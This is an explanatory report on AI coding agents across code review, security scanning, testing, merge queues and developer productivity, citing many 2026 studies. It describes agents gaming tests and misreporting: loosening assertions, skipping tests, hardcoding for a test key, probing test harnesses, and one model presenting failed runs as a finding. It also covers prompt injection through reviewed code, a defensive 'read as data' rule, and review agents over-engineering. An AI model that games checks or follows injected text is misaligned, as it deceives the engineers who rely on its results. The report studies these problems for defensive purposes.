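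A resolved comment doesn't prove that anyone fixed the code, since a developer may close it just to clear the page. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) makes this point about published resolution rates in general. It applies to one of the better-known figures, from the appliance maker Beko, where 73.8% of automated comments were resolved.

Microsoft (2026) says that its AI review covers 90% of the company's pull requests and speeds up their completion by more than 10%. It doesn't say how it measured the speed-up or what it compared. Pull requests could finish sooner because the agent catches problems early, or because people read less carefully once an agent has commented, so the speed-up is weak evidence of better review. Meta already lets an automated system approve some low-risk changes (*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, 2026).

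### Can an agent review its own work?

Agents often review code written by the same product. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million agent-written pull requests on public GitHub and found that 248,641 had received at least one review from an agent. In 208,145 of these, the same product wrote and reviewed the change. A different product reviewed 45,269, and some had both kinds of review. A product may use different models to write and review code, so these counts don't measure how often a model reviewed its own code.

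Some users are alarmed by the idea of Claude reviewing code that Claude wrote. When Anthropic launched Code Review, InfoQ (2026) quoted one who objected, "This does not even meet minimum safety standard." A model might miss the same problems in review that it missed when writing the code, or rate its own work too highly.

Models overlook faults in their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake that GPT-6 Astra failed to notice in an earlier round. It ran an experiment on other models with so small a token budget that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about those models.

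Models seem to judge their own code too kindly when they know it is theirs, but not when authorship is hidden. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rated their own patches as more correct than identical patches attributed to others. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), models chose between two solutions without being told who had written them. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time. But Gemini and DeepSeek also preferred Claude's, 63.4% and 64.2% of the time, so authorship did not explain most of the preference. Once the researchers removed differences in surface style, no model showed a significant preference for its own code.

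An obvious remedy, starting a fresh session in which the reviewer sees the code without the conversation that produced it, has a small measured benefit. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared the options by F1, a score that combines precision and recall. A fresh session scored 28.6% and a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly worse than the fresh session. Telling an agent to "check again" in the same conversation therefore looks like a poor use of a second review.

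Adding a review by a different model may catch more errors than adding another by the same model. In Song's study of second models, a fresh review by the model that had written the material plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two fresh reviews by the original model found 42.7%. However, the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the gain could come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from the difference between the models. A lightweight outside model did no better than the original one.

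Xiang and colleagues found clearer evidence that ability matters. They had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, running in Codex, write solutions to 116 programming-contest problems and review their own and each other's drafts. The reviewer couldn't run the code, and returned either the original or a corrected version. The table shows the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
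|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts considerably, so self-review can work. But when it reviewed Claude's drafts, it broke 13 working programs and fixed only three, because it was the weaker of the two models on these problems. The damage would probably be smaller in ordinary code review, where an agent posts comments and the author can reject bad ones, unless the engineer lets the writing agent apply every comment automatically.

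Different models also make some of the same mistakes. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Errors were more strongly correlated among larger, more accurate models, so switching models may help less as models improve.

The best-supported choice for now is a reviewer at least as capable as the agent that wrote the code, working in a fresh session and not told who wrote it. Using a different model family is also sensible where the cost allows. In *My Robot Army*, the podcaster and developer Conor Bronsdon (2026) describes using reviewers from other model families, but only after the writing agent has run automated checks and tests and the change has passed. If the tests are sound, running the code gives evidence that doesn't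 depend on another model's opinion.

### What teams do now

*Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…* (Kerner, November 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom answered every question. LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders, ran the survey. CodeRabbit, which sells a review agent, sponsored it and has an interest in making review look like an urgent problem.

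Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. But 82% said developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand before it is merged. Only 14% said their organisations had clearly defined standards for reviewing such code and applied them consistently. Another 42% said their organisations had guidelines but applied them unevenly, and 42% said the matter was left to each team.

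The human reviews may be fairly shallow. In the survey, 58% said they understood the intent of AI-generated changes but not every detail, and 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Only 18% thought reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the rest of the system. Review agents are also weak at judging this, so both human reviewers and agents could miss a change that works but fits badly into the system.

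Respondents also disagreed about who is accountable for how a change behaves in production when one agent writes it, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Forty-eight percent said the person who requested the change, and 14% said the person who approved it.

Of the respondents, 74% said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This protects a team against false alarms but doesn't catch bugs the tool misses. To count those, a team has to record the defects that reach its users and check whether the tool flagged them. Only 22% of respondents said that their organisations track defects that reach users.

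## What do security-review agents add?

Security-review agents have helped researchers find serious flaws in software that experts had studied for decades, and they can often show that a flaw is real by triggering it. They are less reliable at judging whether a flaw matters. A person still has to assess each report, and some open-source projects now receive more reports than their maintainers can handle.

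### Looking for what an attacker could do

A security reviewer looks for ways someone could deliberately misuse a change, while an ordinary reviewer mainly checks whether it does what its author intended. The fix in the payments service works for every honest customer and fails only when someone sends another customer's key. Tests of normal use would probably never include such a request.

Missed security flaws also do more harm than missed ordinary bugs. If a review catches nine of ten ordinary bugs, users run into one bug instead of ten. But an attacker needs only one way in, so if a service has ten flaws that each expose card details, fixing nine may leave customers nearly as exposed as before. Security reviewers therefore have good reason to favor recall over precision, but somebody has to sort through the extra false alarms.

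### From a suspicion to a tested fix

Products differ in detail, but a full security review has roughly six steps. For the payments fix, they would look like this:

1. Model the threats. The agent or the engineer lists what needs protecting, who might attack it and what that person controls. Here, any customer controls everything in their own request, including the key.
2. Search the code. The agent follows the key through the program and looks for a check that it belongs to the customer who sent it. It doesn't find one.
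3. Confirm the flaw. In an isolated copy of the service with invented customers, the agent tries the request and records what comes back.
4. Propose a fix, such as tying each key to the account that created it.
5. Retest. The agent repeats the request that worked before, tries close variants and runs the ordinary tests.
6. Pass the case to a person, who decides how serious the flaw is and whether to merge the fix.

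Step 3 cuts false alarms because running the program tests whether a suspected flaw is real. The agent may have misread the code or overlooked a check in another file. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides by the founder of the data-transfer tool curl, describes an early AI-written report of a crash that never happened in a function that didn't exist, which could not have come with a working demonstration.

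Agents have become good at reproducing known vulnerabilities. In June 2026, SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests this skill. Finding unknown vulnerabilities is harder. Failing to reproduce a suspected flaw doesn't prove that the code is safe, since some flaws appear only on certain systems or with unusual timing. A team that discards every unconfirmed finding will see fewer false alarms but may miss real vulnerabilities.

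### What rule-based scanners miss

Teams have long used scanners that check code against fixed rules, such as the common rule that flags user text going straight into a database query. These scanners cost little to run and give the same result every time. But no general rule requires a payment key to belong to the customer who sends it, because that depends on what the key is for. An agent can often work this out from the surrounding code and documentation.

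Stenberg says the improvements over earlier tools include AI analysers' ability to examine code that doesn't compile, follow it into outside libraries, draw on knowledge of internet protocols and write demonstrations of the flaws they report. This is one experienced maintainer's judgement rather than a measured comparison. The curl project still uses conventional analysers too, which seems sensible because they reliably catch the patterns they have rules for.

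### An outside check on an agent's findings

Curl is a demanding test for a security agent because experts have examined its code for decades. AISLE (2026), which sells a security analyser, reports that its product found six new CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) in curl. Anthropic's Claude Mythos model had found one by May 2026. In June, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, presumably using OpenAI's models, spent a week on curl and raised 22 issues, one of which the project was treating as a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg's email *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

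The most informative result comes from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities. On 5 November 2026 it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with material for reproducing it. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
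| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The scanner found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases, but only five were vulnerabilities. Confirmation had shown that the program misbehaved, but not that an attacker could gain anything from it. Many of the problems were theoretical, and no user had run into them. The maintainers had also recently raised their standard for a low-severity vulnerability, so more of these findings would probably have counted as vulnerabilities earlier in the year.

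The completely wrong finding had the issue backwards, so its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to fix. Some of the other patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to analyse the report and write the fix. Letting an agent apply its own security patches automatically would be a considerable risk.

### Agents on company backlogs

Much security work inside companies deals with known problems. *How Microsoft 1ES uses agentic AI to take on security and compliance* (JennyF, 2026) describes a common failure. An automated tool updates a flawed library, CI passes, and the change gets merged. Then the service fails in production, or the alert reopens, because the fix also needed changes to the code.

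An update to the XStream library shows why. The old version accepted any type of object by default, but the new one accepts only types that the program explicitly permits, so Microsoft's agent has to find each place that uses the library and list the permitted types there. It works from a "skill", a written file of the steps and edge cases that an expert would consider. The agent compiles the code, runs tests and opens a pull request. It is supposed to stop and ask when unsure, and people approve every change.

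JennyF reports that work that took 15 to 18 hours by hand now takes about nine. That is a saving of 40% to 50%, although Microsoft reports 50% to 60% and doesn't say how it measured the hours. Some compliance tasks fell from three or four hours to 30 minutes. One team said the agents removed up to about 90% of the early work but none of the effort of validating and deploying the fix.

Carlson (2026) is similarly enthusiastic about a much smaller operation. In *Nineteen security agents, one findings folder*, he describes a set of agents that he built and runs largely alone at the data-monitoring company Monte Carlo. One reviews every pull request, and others audit access rights, sort vulnerabilities or look for software that staff have set up without approval. He first tried giving many of these jobs to a single agent, but it mixed up subjects and confidently followed the wrong procedures.

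Carlson's agents file a median of six tickets per business day and none on weekends, when nobody is there to read them. The median agent-filed ticket closed in about two hours, compared with about 18 hours for tickets filed by people, but the agents may be filing easier ones. Carlson gives no count of false alarms or missed problems.

### The PHP fixes of October 2026

Nearly 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 its developers released fixes for two critical, decades-old flaws that could let an attacker take control of a web server without a password. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, reports that officials in countries including the United States and Japan told organisations to update or consider taking their sites offline.

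A PHP developer had already seen the first signs of one of them in 2024, while fixing a problem from an outside audit. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), no fix followed because each option risked breaking existing software or creating new problems, and the security team, which decided by consensus, struggled to choose. The work stalled and restarted for months because nobody had shown that an attacker could use the flaw.

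The security firm Calif began an AI-assisted audit on 30 July 2026 under an OpenAI-funded programme. On 11 August it reported that an attacker could use the flaw to run code on a server. OpenAI reported the same root cause that day, and Google's security company Wiz did so on 24 August. The fix then became the top priority for the Foundation's security staff. In this case the audits mainly helped by confirming that the flaw was exploitable, which ended the argument over whether it was urgent.

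It is hard to say how much credit the models deserve. Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that the firm thought knowing PHP's history mattered more. Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the team hadn't expected to find anything critical, since others had already audited PHP extensively with AI assistance. The team found the flaw within days by asking questions based on a related flaw that Stefan Esser, now a colleague, had discovered in 2004. A security agent's report of "no problems found" is therefore weak evidence that code is safe, particularly if no expert has told the agent where to look.

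Fixing the flaws took longer than finding them. Ten weeks passed between Calif's report and the release, and news of the flaws leaked shortly before the fixes were ready. In November, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported another round of critical patches, one of which addressed an incomplete fix from October.

### More reports than people can assess

The workload has grown quickly. The curl project, for example, received three or four security reports a week in September 2025 (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). By May 2026 it was getting more than one a day, according to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. In October 2026 it received about ten a day for several days (Stenberg's email *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*).

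The maintainers take anywhere from hours to days to assess a report. If each of a day's ten reports took one person three hours, they would fill the working day of nearly four people. Curl's security team had seven members in September 2025.

Better reports haven't solved the problem. Maintainers could dismiss an invented crash fairly quickly, but a detailed, mostly accurate report takes longer to judge. They can't ignore it either, because a real vulnerability endangers users no matter who or what found it, as Stenberg (2026) argues in *ignore the slop*.

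Other projects still get plenty of invalid reports. Daubois (2026) writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that between 1 July and mid-October, the team published 15 CVEs and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, failed to reproduce or didn't describe vulnerabilities. Ruling out a crash that doesn't reproduce takes the team as long as confirming a real bug. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google stopped accepting some reports to the program after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers.

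Stenberg's slides include an example from the company Contrast Security in which sorting an AI scan's findings would cost far more than the scan itself. The scan covered a program with 1.8 million lines, cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, sorting them would take one engineer 1,780 hours, or about 44 working weeks, and cost $128,000. The half hour per finding is an assumption, but even at three minutes each, the labour would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

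After triage, somebody has to fix the real flaws. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that patching is the new bottleneck. PHP's experience fits that view, because any fix risked breaking other people's software. In curl, fixes are usually quick once the maintainers have confirmed a problem, so assessment is the harder part. Even so, 11 of the bugs from Anthropic's scan were still open two weeks after the report arrived.

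Maintainers have started to ration their attention. Since 26 October 2026, curl has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public so that outsiders can help, even though this gives attackers slightly longer to use a flaw before it is fixed. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) calls the change part of a "survival strategy". The project also limits each contributor to two open pull requests.

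Agents can do some of the sorting. PHP's team uses an OpenAI model to check reports' claims and group reports with the same root cause, while a person makes every decision. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the programme behind Calif's audit, security engineers check findings before maintainers see them and then help with patches and tests. An engineer who runs a security agent on her own team's code can similarly ask for one report per root cause, with a demonstration, a plain explanation of what an attacker would gain and a tested patch.

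### When the code contains instructions for the agent

A security agent reads text that strangers may have written, including proposed changes, comments in the code, bug reports and outside libraries. The agent's language model receives this text together with its instructions and can't always tell the two apart. An attacker can therefore put instructions for the agent in the material it is reviewing, a technique called prompt injection. The attacker might want the agent to overlook a flaw, reveal a secret or use one of its tools.

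Some of the abilities that make agents useful also expose them to prompt injection. Stenberg sees it as an improvement that AI analysers take comments into account, but a scanner that ignores comments can't be misled by them. Injected text can also spread from agent to agent. Carlson's agents pass their results through a shared folder, under a rule that each finding is "read as data, never as instructions". The rule is sensible, but a model may not always follow it.

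It is safer to assume that an injection will sometimes succeed and to limit the damage it can do. Most of Carlson's agents have read-only access, and those that respond to incidents or contact employees need a person's approval before they act. For an agent that reviews code, the same reasoning suggests withholding at least the following:

- **Live credentials and customer data.** The isolated copy needs only invented accounts, and an agent can't leak a password it doesn't have.
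- **Open internet access.** An agent that has just confirmed an unpatched flaw holds information that attackers would want.
- **The power to approve, merge or release a change.** If hidden text persuades the agent that a change is safe, the change should still have to pass other checks.
- **Control over its own rules.** The agent shouldn't be able to edit its instructions, switch off CI checks or delete earlier findings.

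## What do testing and check-in agents do?

Test agents and check-in agents both rely on automated tests to tell good changes from bad ones. This works only if the tests would fail on bad code and no agent has rigged them. When many agents submit changes at once, the changes also need to be tested together, because two that work separately can break the program when combined.

### How an agent writes a test

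An automated test is a short program that runs a piece of code on chosen inputs and compares the result with an expected one. For the double charge in the payments service, a test agent would do roughly the following:

1. Read the issue, the change and the existing tests to learn what the code should do and how the team writes its tests.
2. Choose a case. Here, a customer sends the same payment with the same key twice.
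3. Set up an invented customer and an empty database, and send both requests.
4. State the expected result in a line called an assertion. The database must hold exactly one charge.
5. Run the test on the old code, where it should fail, and on the new code, where it should pass.
6. Repeat the run a few times, because a "flaky" test that passes or fails at random tells the team very little.

Skipping step 5 is risky because a test that has never failed may be unable to fail. If the agent leaves out the assertion, or only checks for "at least one charge", the test passes on both versions.

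If the agent takes the expected result in step 4 from the issue, the test compares the code with what the engineer wanted. If it instead runs the new code and copies the output, the test will pass whether or not the code is right, and it will preserve any bug in the code. Writing the tests in a separate session, as OpenAI advises, makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the agent in the new session can still read the code.

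Many teams judge their tests by coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during testing. High coverage shows that most lines ran, but not that the tests checked the results.

### Planting faults to check the tests

Mutation testing checks whether the tests would detect a mistake. A tool makes one small change to the code, creating a "mutant", and reruns the tests. If any test fails, the tests have killed the mutant. If they all pass, the mutant survives, and the tests may have a gap.

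Suppose the payments service treats a request as a repeat if it arrives fewer than 24 hours after an earlier one with the same key. The service counts in whole hours, so the rule is a single line, "repeat if hours < 24". The table shows whether each of three tests would pass on the original rule and on four mutants.

| Version of the rule | After 1 hour, expect a repeat | After 48 hours, expect a new payment | After 24 hours, expect a new payment |
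|---|---|---|---|
| hours < 24 (original) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| always a repeat | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| hours > 24 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| hours ≤ 24 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| hours ≤ 23 | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The one-hour test runs the code's only line, so coverage is 100%, but it kills just one of the four mutants. The 48-hour test kills one more. Only a test at exactly 24 hours kills the mutant "hours ≤ 24", which is the kind of mistake programmers often make.

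No test can kill the last mutant, because in whole hours "at most 23" means the same as "fewer than 24". Testers call this an equivalent mutant. Someone has to recognise it, or a test agent may keep trying to write a test that can't exist. Mutation testing also takes a lot of computing, so teams tend to save it for new or sensitive code. If the tests take two minutes to run, running them on 100 mutants takes more than three hours of machine time.

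### Agent-written tests at Meta

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Gulati and colleagues, 2025) describes ACH, a system that uses language models both to plant faults of a particular kind, in this case privacy faults, and to write tests for the ones that no existing test catches. Meta applied it to 10,795 classes (units of code) from seven of its software platforms. ACH generated 9,095 mutants (versions of the code with a planted fault) and 571 tests, or about one test for every 16 mutants.

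A model also detected equivalent mutants with 79% precision and 47% recall, which rose to 95% and 96% with simple preprocessing.

At events where Messenger and WhatsApp engineers tried the system, they accepted 73% of its tests but judged only 36% relevant to privacy. At least half of the tests they accepted were therefore ones they hadn't judged relevant to the system's purpose. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), also from Meta, reports that engineers were more likely to accept a test they considered irrelevant if it raised coverage, which partly explains the gap. Each of these tests also caught a planted fault that the existing tests missed. The acceptance rate shows that engineers thought the tests worth keeping, but not how many real bugs the tests went on to prevent.

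ACH's tests must pass consistently on the current code, so they can catch later mistakes, which is useful when agents rewrite code often, but they can't reveal existing bugs. A test that reveals an existing bug needs an expected result from the issue or from a person.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

An agent told to make the tests pass can do so without fixing anything. In the payments service, it could change the test's requirement from "exactly one charge" to "at least one charge", or mark the test as skipped. It could also write code that works only for the test. If the test always uses the key "test-123", code that blocks a second charge for that key alone will pass, while real customers still pay twice. An engineer who looks only at the CI result can't tell these changes from a proper fix.

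AI researchers call such behaviour reward hacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. It covers 20 models, including these:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
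| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table could be due to chance. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance. On 100 tasks like Gray Swan's, an engineer could expect about one case of cheating from the best model and 63 from the worst.

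Gray Swan's definition also covers much more than tampering with tests. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared store of build files deleted a file another team was still using. The figures therefore don't measure how often each model weakens a test. Everyday tickets also probably offer fewer chances to cheat than the scenarios do.

User reports can't fill that gap. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents, of which a language model labelled 45 as test tampering and 217 as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints, and users can only report what they notice, and a loosened test assertion is much easier to overlook than a deleted folder.

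Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks, in which success meant finding a secret piece of text. Without a warning, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly. In the other passes they cheated, for instance by looking up a published solution. The strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more when told not to. Cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the systems that ran the test.

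A team can instead make cheating harder. If CI takes the tests and its own settings from the shared codebase rather than from the agent's branch, the writing agent can't weaken them. But legitimate changes often need new tests. For example, if the company decides to remember keys for 72 hours, the 48-hour test above becomes wrong. One solution is to submit test edits as a separate change, which is usually short enough for a person to read closely.

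An agent can fit its code to locked tests, but hidden tests can prevent this. For example, code that works only for the key "test-123" will fail a hidden test that uses a random key. This protection weakens if the agent sees detailed failure messages and can retry without limit, because it can then fit the code to the hidden tests too. Vaguer messages prevent this but make it harder for the agent to fix real bugs.

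Mutation testing is another check. If a test suite killed 90 of 100 mutants before an agent edited it and kills only 70 afterward, someone should find out why. The case for all three safeguards is based on how the cheating works rather than on trials with coding teams.

### Bringing parallel changes together

If several agents worked in one copy of the code, they would overwrite each other's edits. One person's half-finished edit can also break the build for everyone else, according to a chapter on version control from Abseil, a Google open-source project. Teams therefore give each agent an isolated working copy, usually a separate folder with its own branch. Git, the version-control system most teams use, has a feature for this called worktrees, which share a single copy of the history.

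Keeping agents in separate folders only postpones clashes between their changes. Smol AI's *High-Throughput Agents Need a Routed Monorepo* points out that two agents working this way can both change how login works, or give the same number to two different database migrations (the numbered steps that alter a database's structure). Even if ten agents all succeed, their changes can still form one long queue for integration.

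While an agent works, other changes reach the shared codebase. The check-in agent then has to rebase the branch, which means reapplying its commits on top of the newest version. If both versions changed the same lines, Git stops and reports a conflict. An agent can often combine the two edits sensibly, but if one edit sets a key's lifetime to 24 hours and the other sets it to 72, the agent should escalate the question. The rebased branch is a new version of the program, so the tests have to run again.

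Git compares only text, so it misses clashes between changes in different files. Suppose change A is the security fix from the payments example. It makes payment lookups require the customer's account number as well as the key, and updates every existing lookup. Meanwhile, another agent writes change B, a refund page that looks up payments by key alone, as the old code allowed.

| Code tested | Result |
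|---|---|
| Shared codebase + A | Pass, because every existing lookup now supplies an account number |
| Shared codebase + B | Pass, because the key alone is still enough |
| Shared codebase + A + B | Fail, because the refund page supplies no account number |

A check-in agent that merged the two changes because each had passed testing separately would break the shared codebase. Every agent that began a task from that version would start with faulty code.

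A merge queue prevents this by testing each change together with the newest version of the codebase and everything ahead of it in the queue. If A is first, the queue tests B on top of A. B fails and leaves the queue, while A merges. The writing agent receives the error message and adds the account number, and B rejoins the queue. This works only if the build or a test checks the refund page's lookup. Otherwise A and B would pass together, and the fault would reach customers.

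Check-in agents can also repair failed builds. The agent reads the log, finds the first error and works out whether the change caused it. Failures often have other causes. mabl (2026), a software-testing company, describes builds that failed because a download broke at random or a machine lacked the right software. In those cases, the build should be run again or the machine fixed. Editing working code until the build happens to pass makes things worse. A repair agent could also weaken a test, as the writing agent could, so the same locks should apply to it.

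### How Anthropic outgrew Git

At most companies, ordinary tools can still handle the volume of merges. Honeycomb, a software company, reports in *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, for example, that merges on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to 70 as its engineers adopted AI.

Anthropic's growth was much greater. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. The company's chart, which Willison (2026) annotates with its model release dates, peaks at 30,401 on 9 September. Merges had already reached 6,000 to 8,000 on weekdays in mid-July, but they fell below 1,000 a day during a "quiet week" at the end of that month. Newman (2026), in *Anthropic's Scion*, was surprised that they also fall at weekends. People probably still determine much of the pace of merging, even though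 Claude is by far the heaviest user of the new source control system.

The problem was getting the code to all the machines that needed it. Git normally gives everyone a complete copy of the repository, including its history. Anthropic keeps its code in one giant repository, whose main branch has almost 100 gigabytes of history. A working copy takes up more than 25 gigabytes even when compressed. CI alone fetches the code about 25 million times a day, or roughly 800 times for every merged change. If each fetch had copied everything, the traffic would have exceeded 600 petabytes (600 million gigabytes) a day.

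Anthropic had avoided this in the usual ways, by fetching only parts of the repository, keeping ready-made snapshots and running several hundred internal mirrors of the Git server. But as merges sped up, the snapshots fell further behind the main branch, according to Junghwan Park's *Anthropic Scion* (2026). The partial copies also made it hard to compare versions or trace who had changed a line.

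Its replacement, Scion, is designed for agents that are always online. A central server keeps the history and performs commits, rebases and merges, while each machine fetches only the files it needs. The work for a commit depends on the size of the change, not the size of the repository.

Rebasing on the server also saves developers from racing each other to merge. Git rejects a change sent to the main branch if another has arrived since the sender last updated, and the sender has to rebase and try again. At 30,000 merges a day, another change arrives about every three seconds. Typesanitizer, a blogger who works on source control at the data company Databricks, notes in *An outsider's perspective on Scion and Mononoke* that Facebook's engineers described server-side rebasing in 2017. The post also argues that Anthropic copied part of Scion's design from Mononoke, Meta's system. Anthropic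 added a credit to its own post two days after publishing it.

Anthropic reports that Scion needs 1/200 of the processing power and memory that the mirrors did. Checkouts take seconds instead of minutes, which freed 25% of the processor capacity used for CI. Seven people built Scion, along with a code-review tool called Antique and about half a dozen related systems, and completed the move in five months. Newman compares this with a similar but harder migration at Google, which took a larger team more than four years. The engineers still had to supervise closely. Agents reviewing the design raised so many hypothetical concerns that skilled engineers had to keep Claude from over-engineering parts of it.

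Few other companies need anything like Scion, which Anthropic says makes sense only for enormous repositories (Rojas, 2026, *An AI lab's code merges jumped from 2,500 a day last spring*). But fetching code can be a heavy load elsewhere too. Esponda, an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, describes a mirror built for the company's CI that handles more than 100 million requests a week, 20 times the traffic it had at launch.

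### When the tests can't keep up

Rojas reports that faster merging moved Anthropic's bottleneck to builds and tests. For a rough estimate of the load, suppose each change goes through CI five times, counting corrections and the merge queue, and each run occupies one machine for 20 minutes. A team that merges 30 changes in an eight-hour day would keep about six machines busy, and a team that merges 70 would need about 15. At 30,000 changes a day, a team would need more than 2,000 machines running around the clock.

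If each test run takes 20 minutes, a queue that tests changes one after another can merge at most 72 changes in 24 hours, and adding machines doesn't raise that limit. A faster queue starts testing change B on top of change A before A's result is in. If A fails, the queue has to test B again without A. If each change has a 2% chance of failing, there is only a 37% chance that all 49 changes ahead of the 50th pass, so the 50th change's first test run is usually wasted.

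The queue can also test changes in batches and merge the whole batch if it passes. With the same 2% failure rate, a batch of ten passes 82% of the time. If the queue retests a failed batch one change at a time, ten changes need about three runs on average instead of ten. A batch of 50 passes only 36% of the time, and its changes need about 33 runs on average. Even a small rise in the failure rate makes many more batches fail, so careless agents use up test capacity that everyone shares.

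A team can also run only the tests that a change is likely to affect. This saves a great deal of machine time, but the tool needs an accurate map of which parts of the program rely on which. If the map left out the refund page's link to the payment lookup, the queue would skip the one test that could catch the clash between A and B.

A merge queue can stall for reasons other than a shortage of machines. At mabl, where output had roughly quadrupled from one quarter to the next, the queue stalled when too many builds started at once. The builds had conflicting machine names and hit the cloud provider's limit of five new machines per request, and automatic retries made the problem worse. When the queue broke, the company could lose a day at a time.

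## Do teams with many agents finish more software?

Teams that adopt agents write much more code but seem to finish only a little more software. One large study of GitHub developers found that AI coding tools together raised commits by 180% and releases by 30%. Another found that companies with agents wrote 30% to 44% more code, but the rise in completed tasks was too small to be sure of. Much of the extra code seems to stall at the steps people still do, especially code review.

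Neither study counted how many agents each engineer ran. Both compared developers or companies before and after they adopted the tools, so they provide little evidence about whether an engineer with ten agents finishes more software than an engineer with two.

### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's confidential data on Copilot use to see when each developer adopted a tool. They compared the developer's activity before and after that date with that of a similar developer one year earlier. The two had been about equally active in the preceding weeks, and the comparison developer had also submitted a pull request on the matching date. Using the earlier year avoids comparing adopters with people who used AI without leaving a public trace.

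The table shows the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the initial burst of experimenting had ended. "Projects" means the repositories a developer contributed to in a week, finished or not.

| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +11% | +14% | +10% |
| Sync agents | +741% | +109% | +65% | +26% | +20% |
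| Async agents | +658% | +34% | +72% | +14% | No separate figure |
| All three together | about +1,630% | about +180% | about +150% | about +50% | about +30% |

Async agents have no figure for releases because they don't publish releases themselves. If their work led a developer to publish more often, the extra releases would probably appear in the row for sync agents.

These percentages are averages of each developer's own change, which differs from the change in total output. Suppose one developer goes from one commit a week to two, and another goes from 100 to 110. The average change is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. Sync agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter, so the averages probably overstate the gain for a busy professional.

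The release figure is also less certain than the others because it covers only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption. Among Claude Code users, that was about 2,800 of 17,300. The figure varies by product too. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, while releases barely changed for users of Copilot's sync agent and Codex, even though Codex users' own commits nearly doubled. Different people choose different products, so this doesn't prove that Claude Code is better at getting software released.

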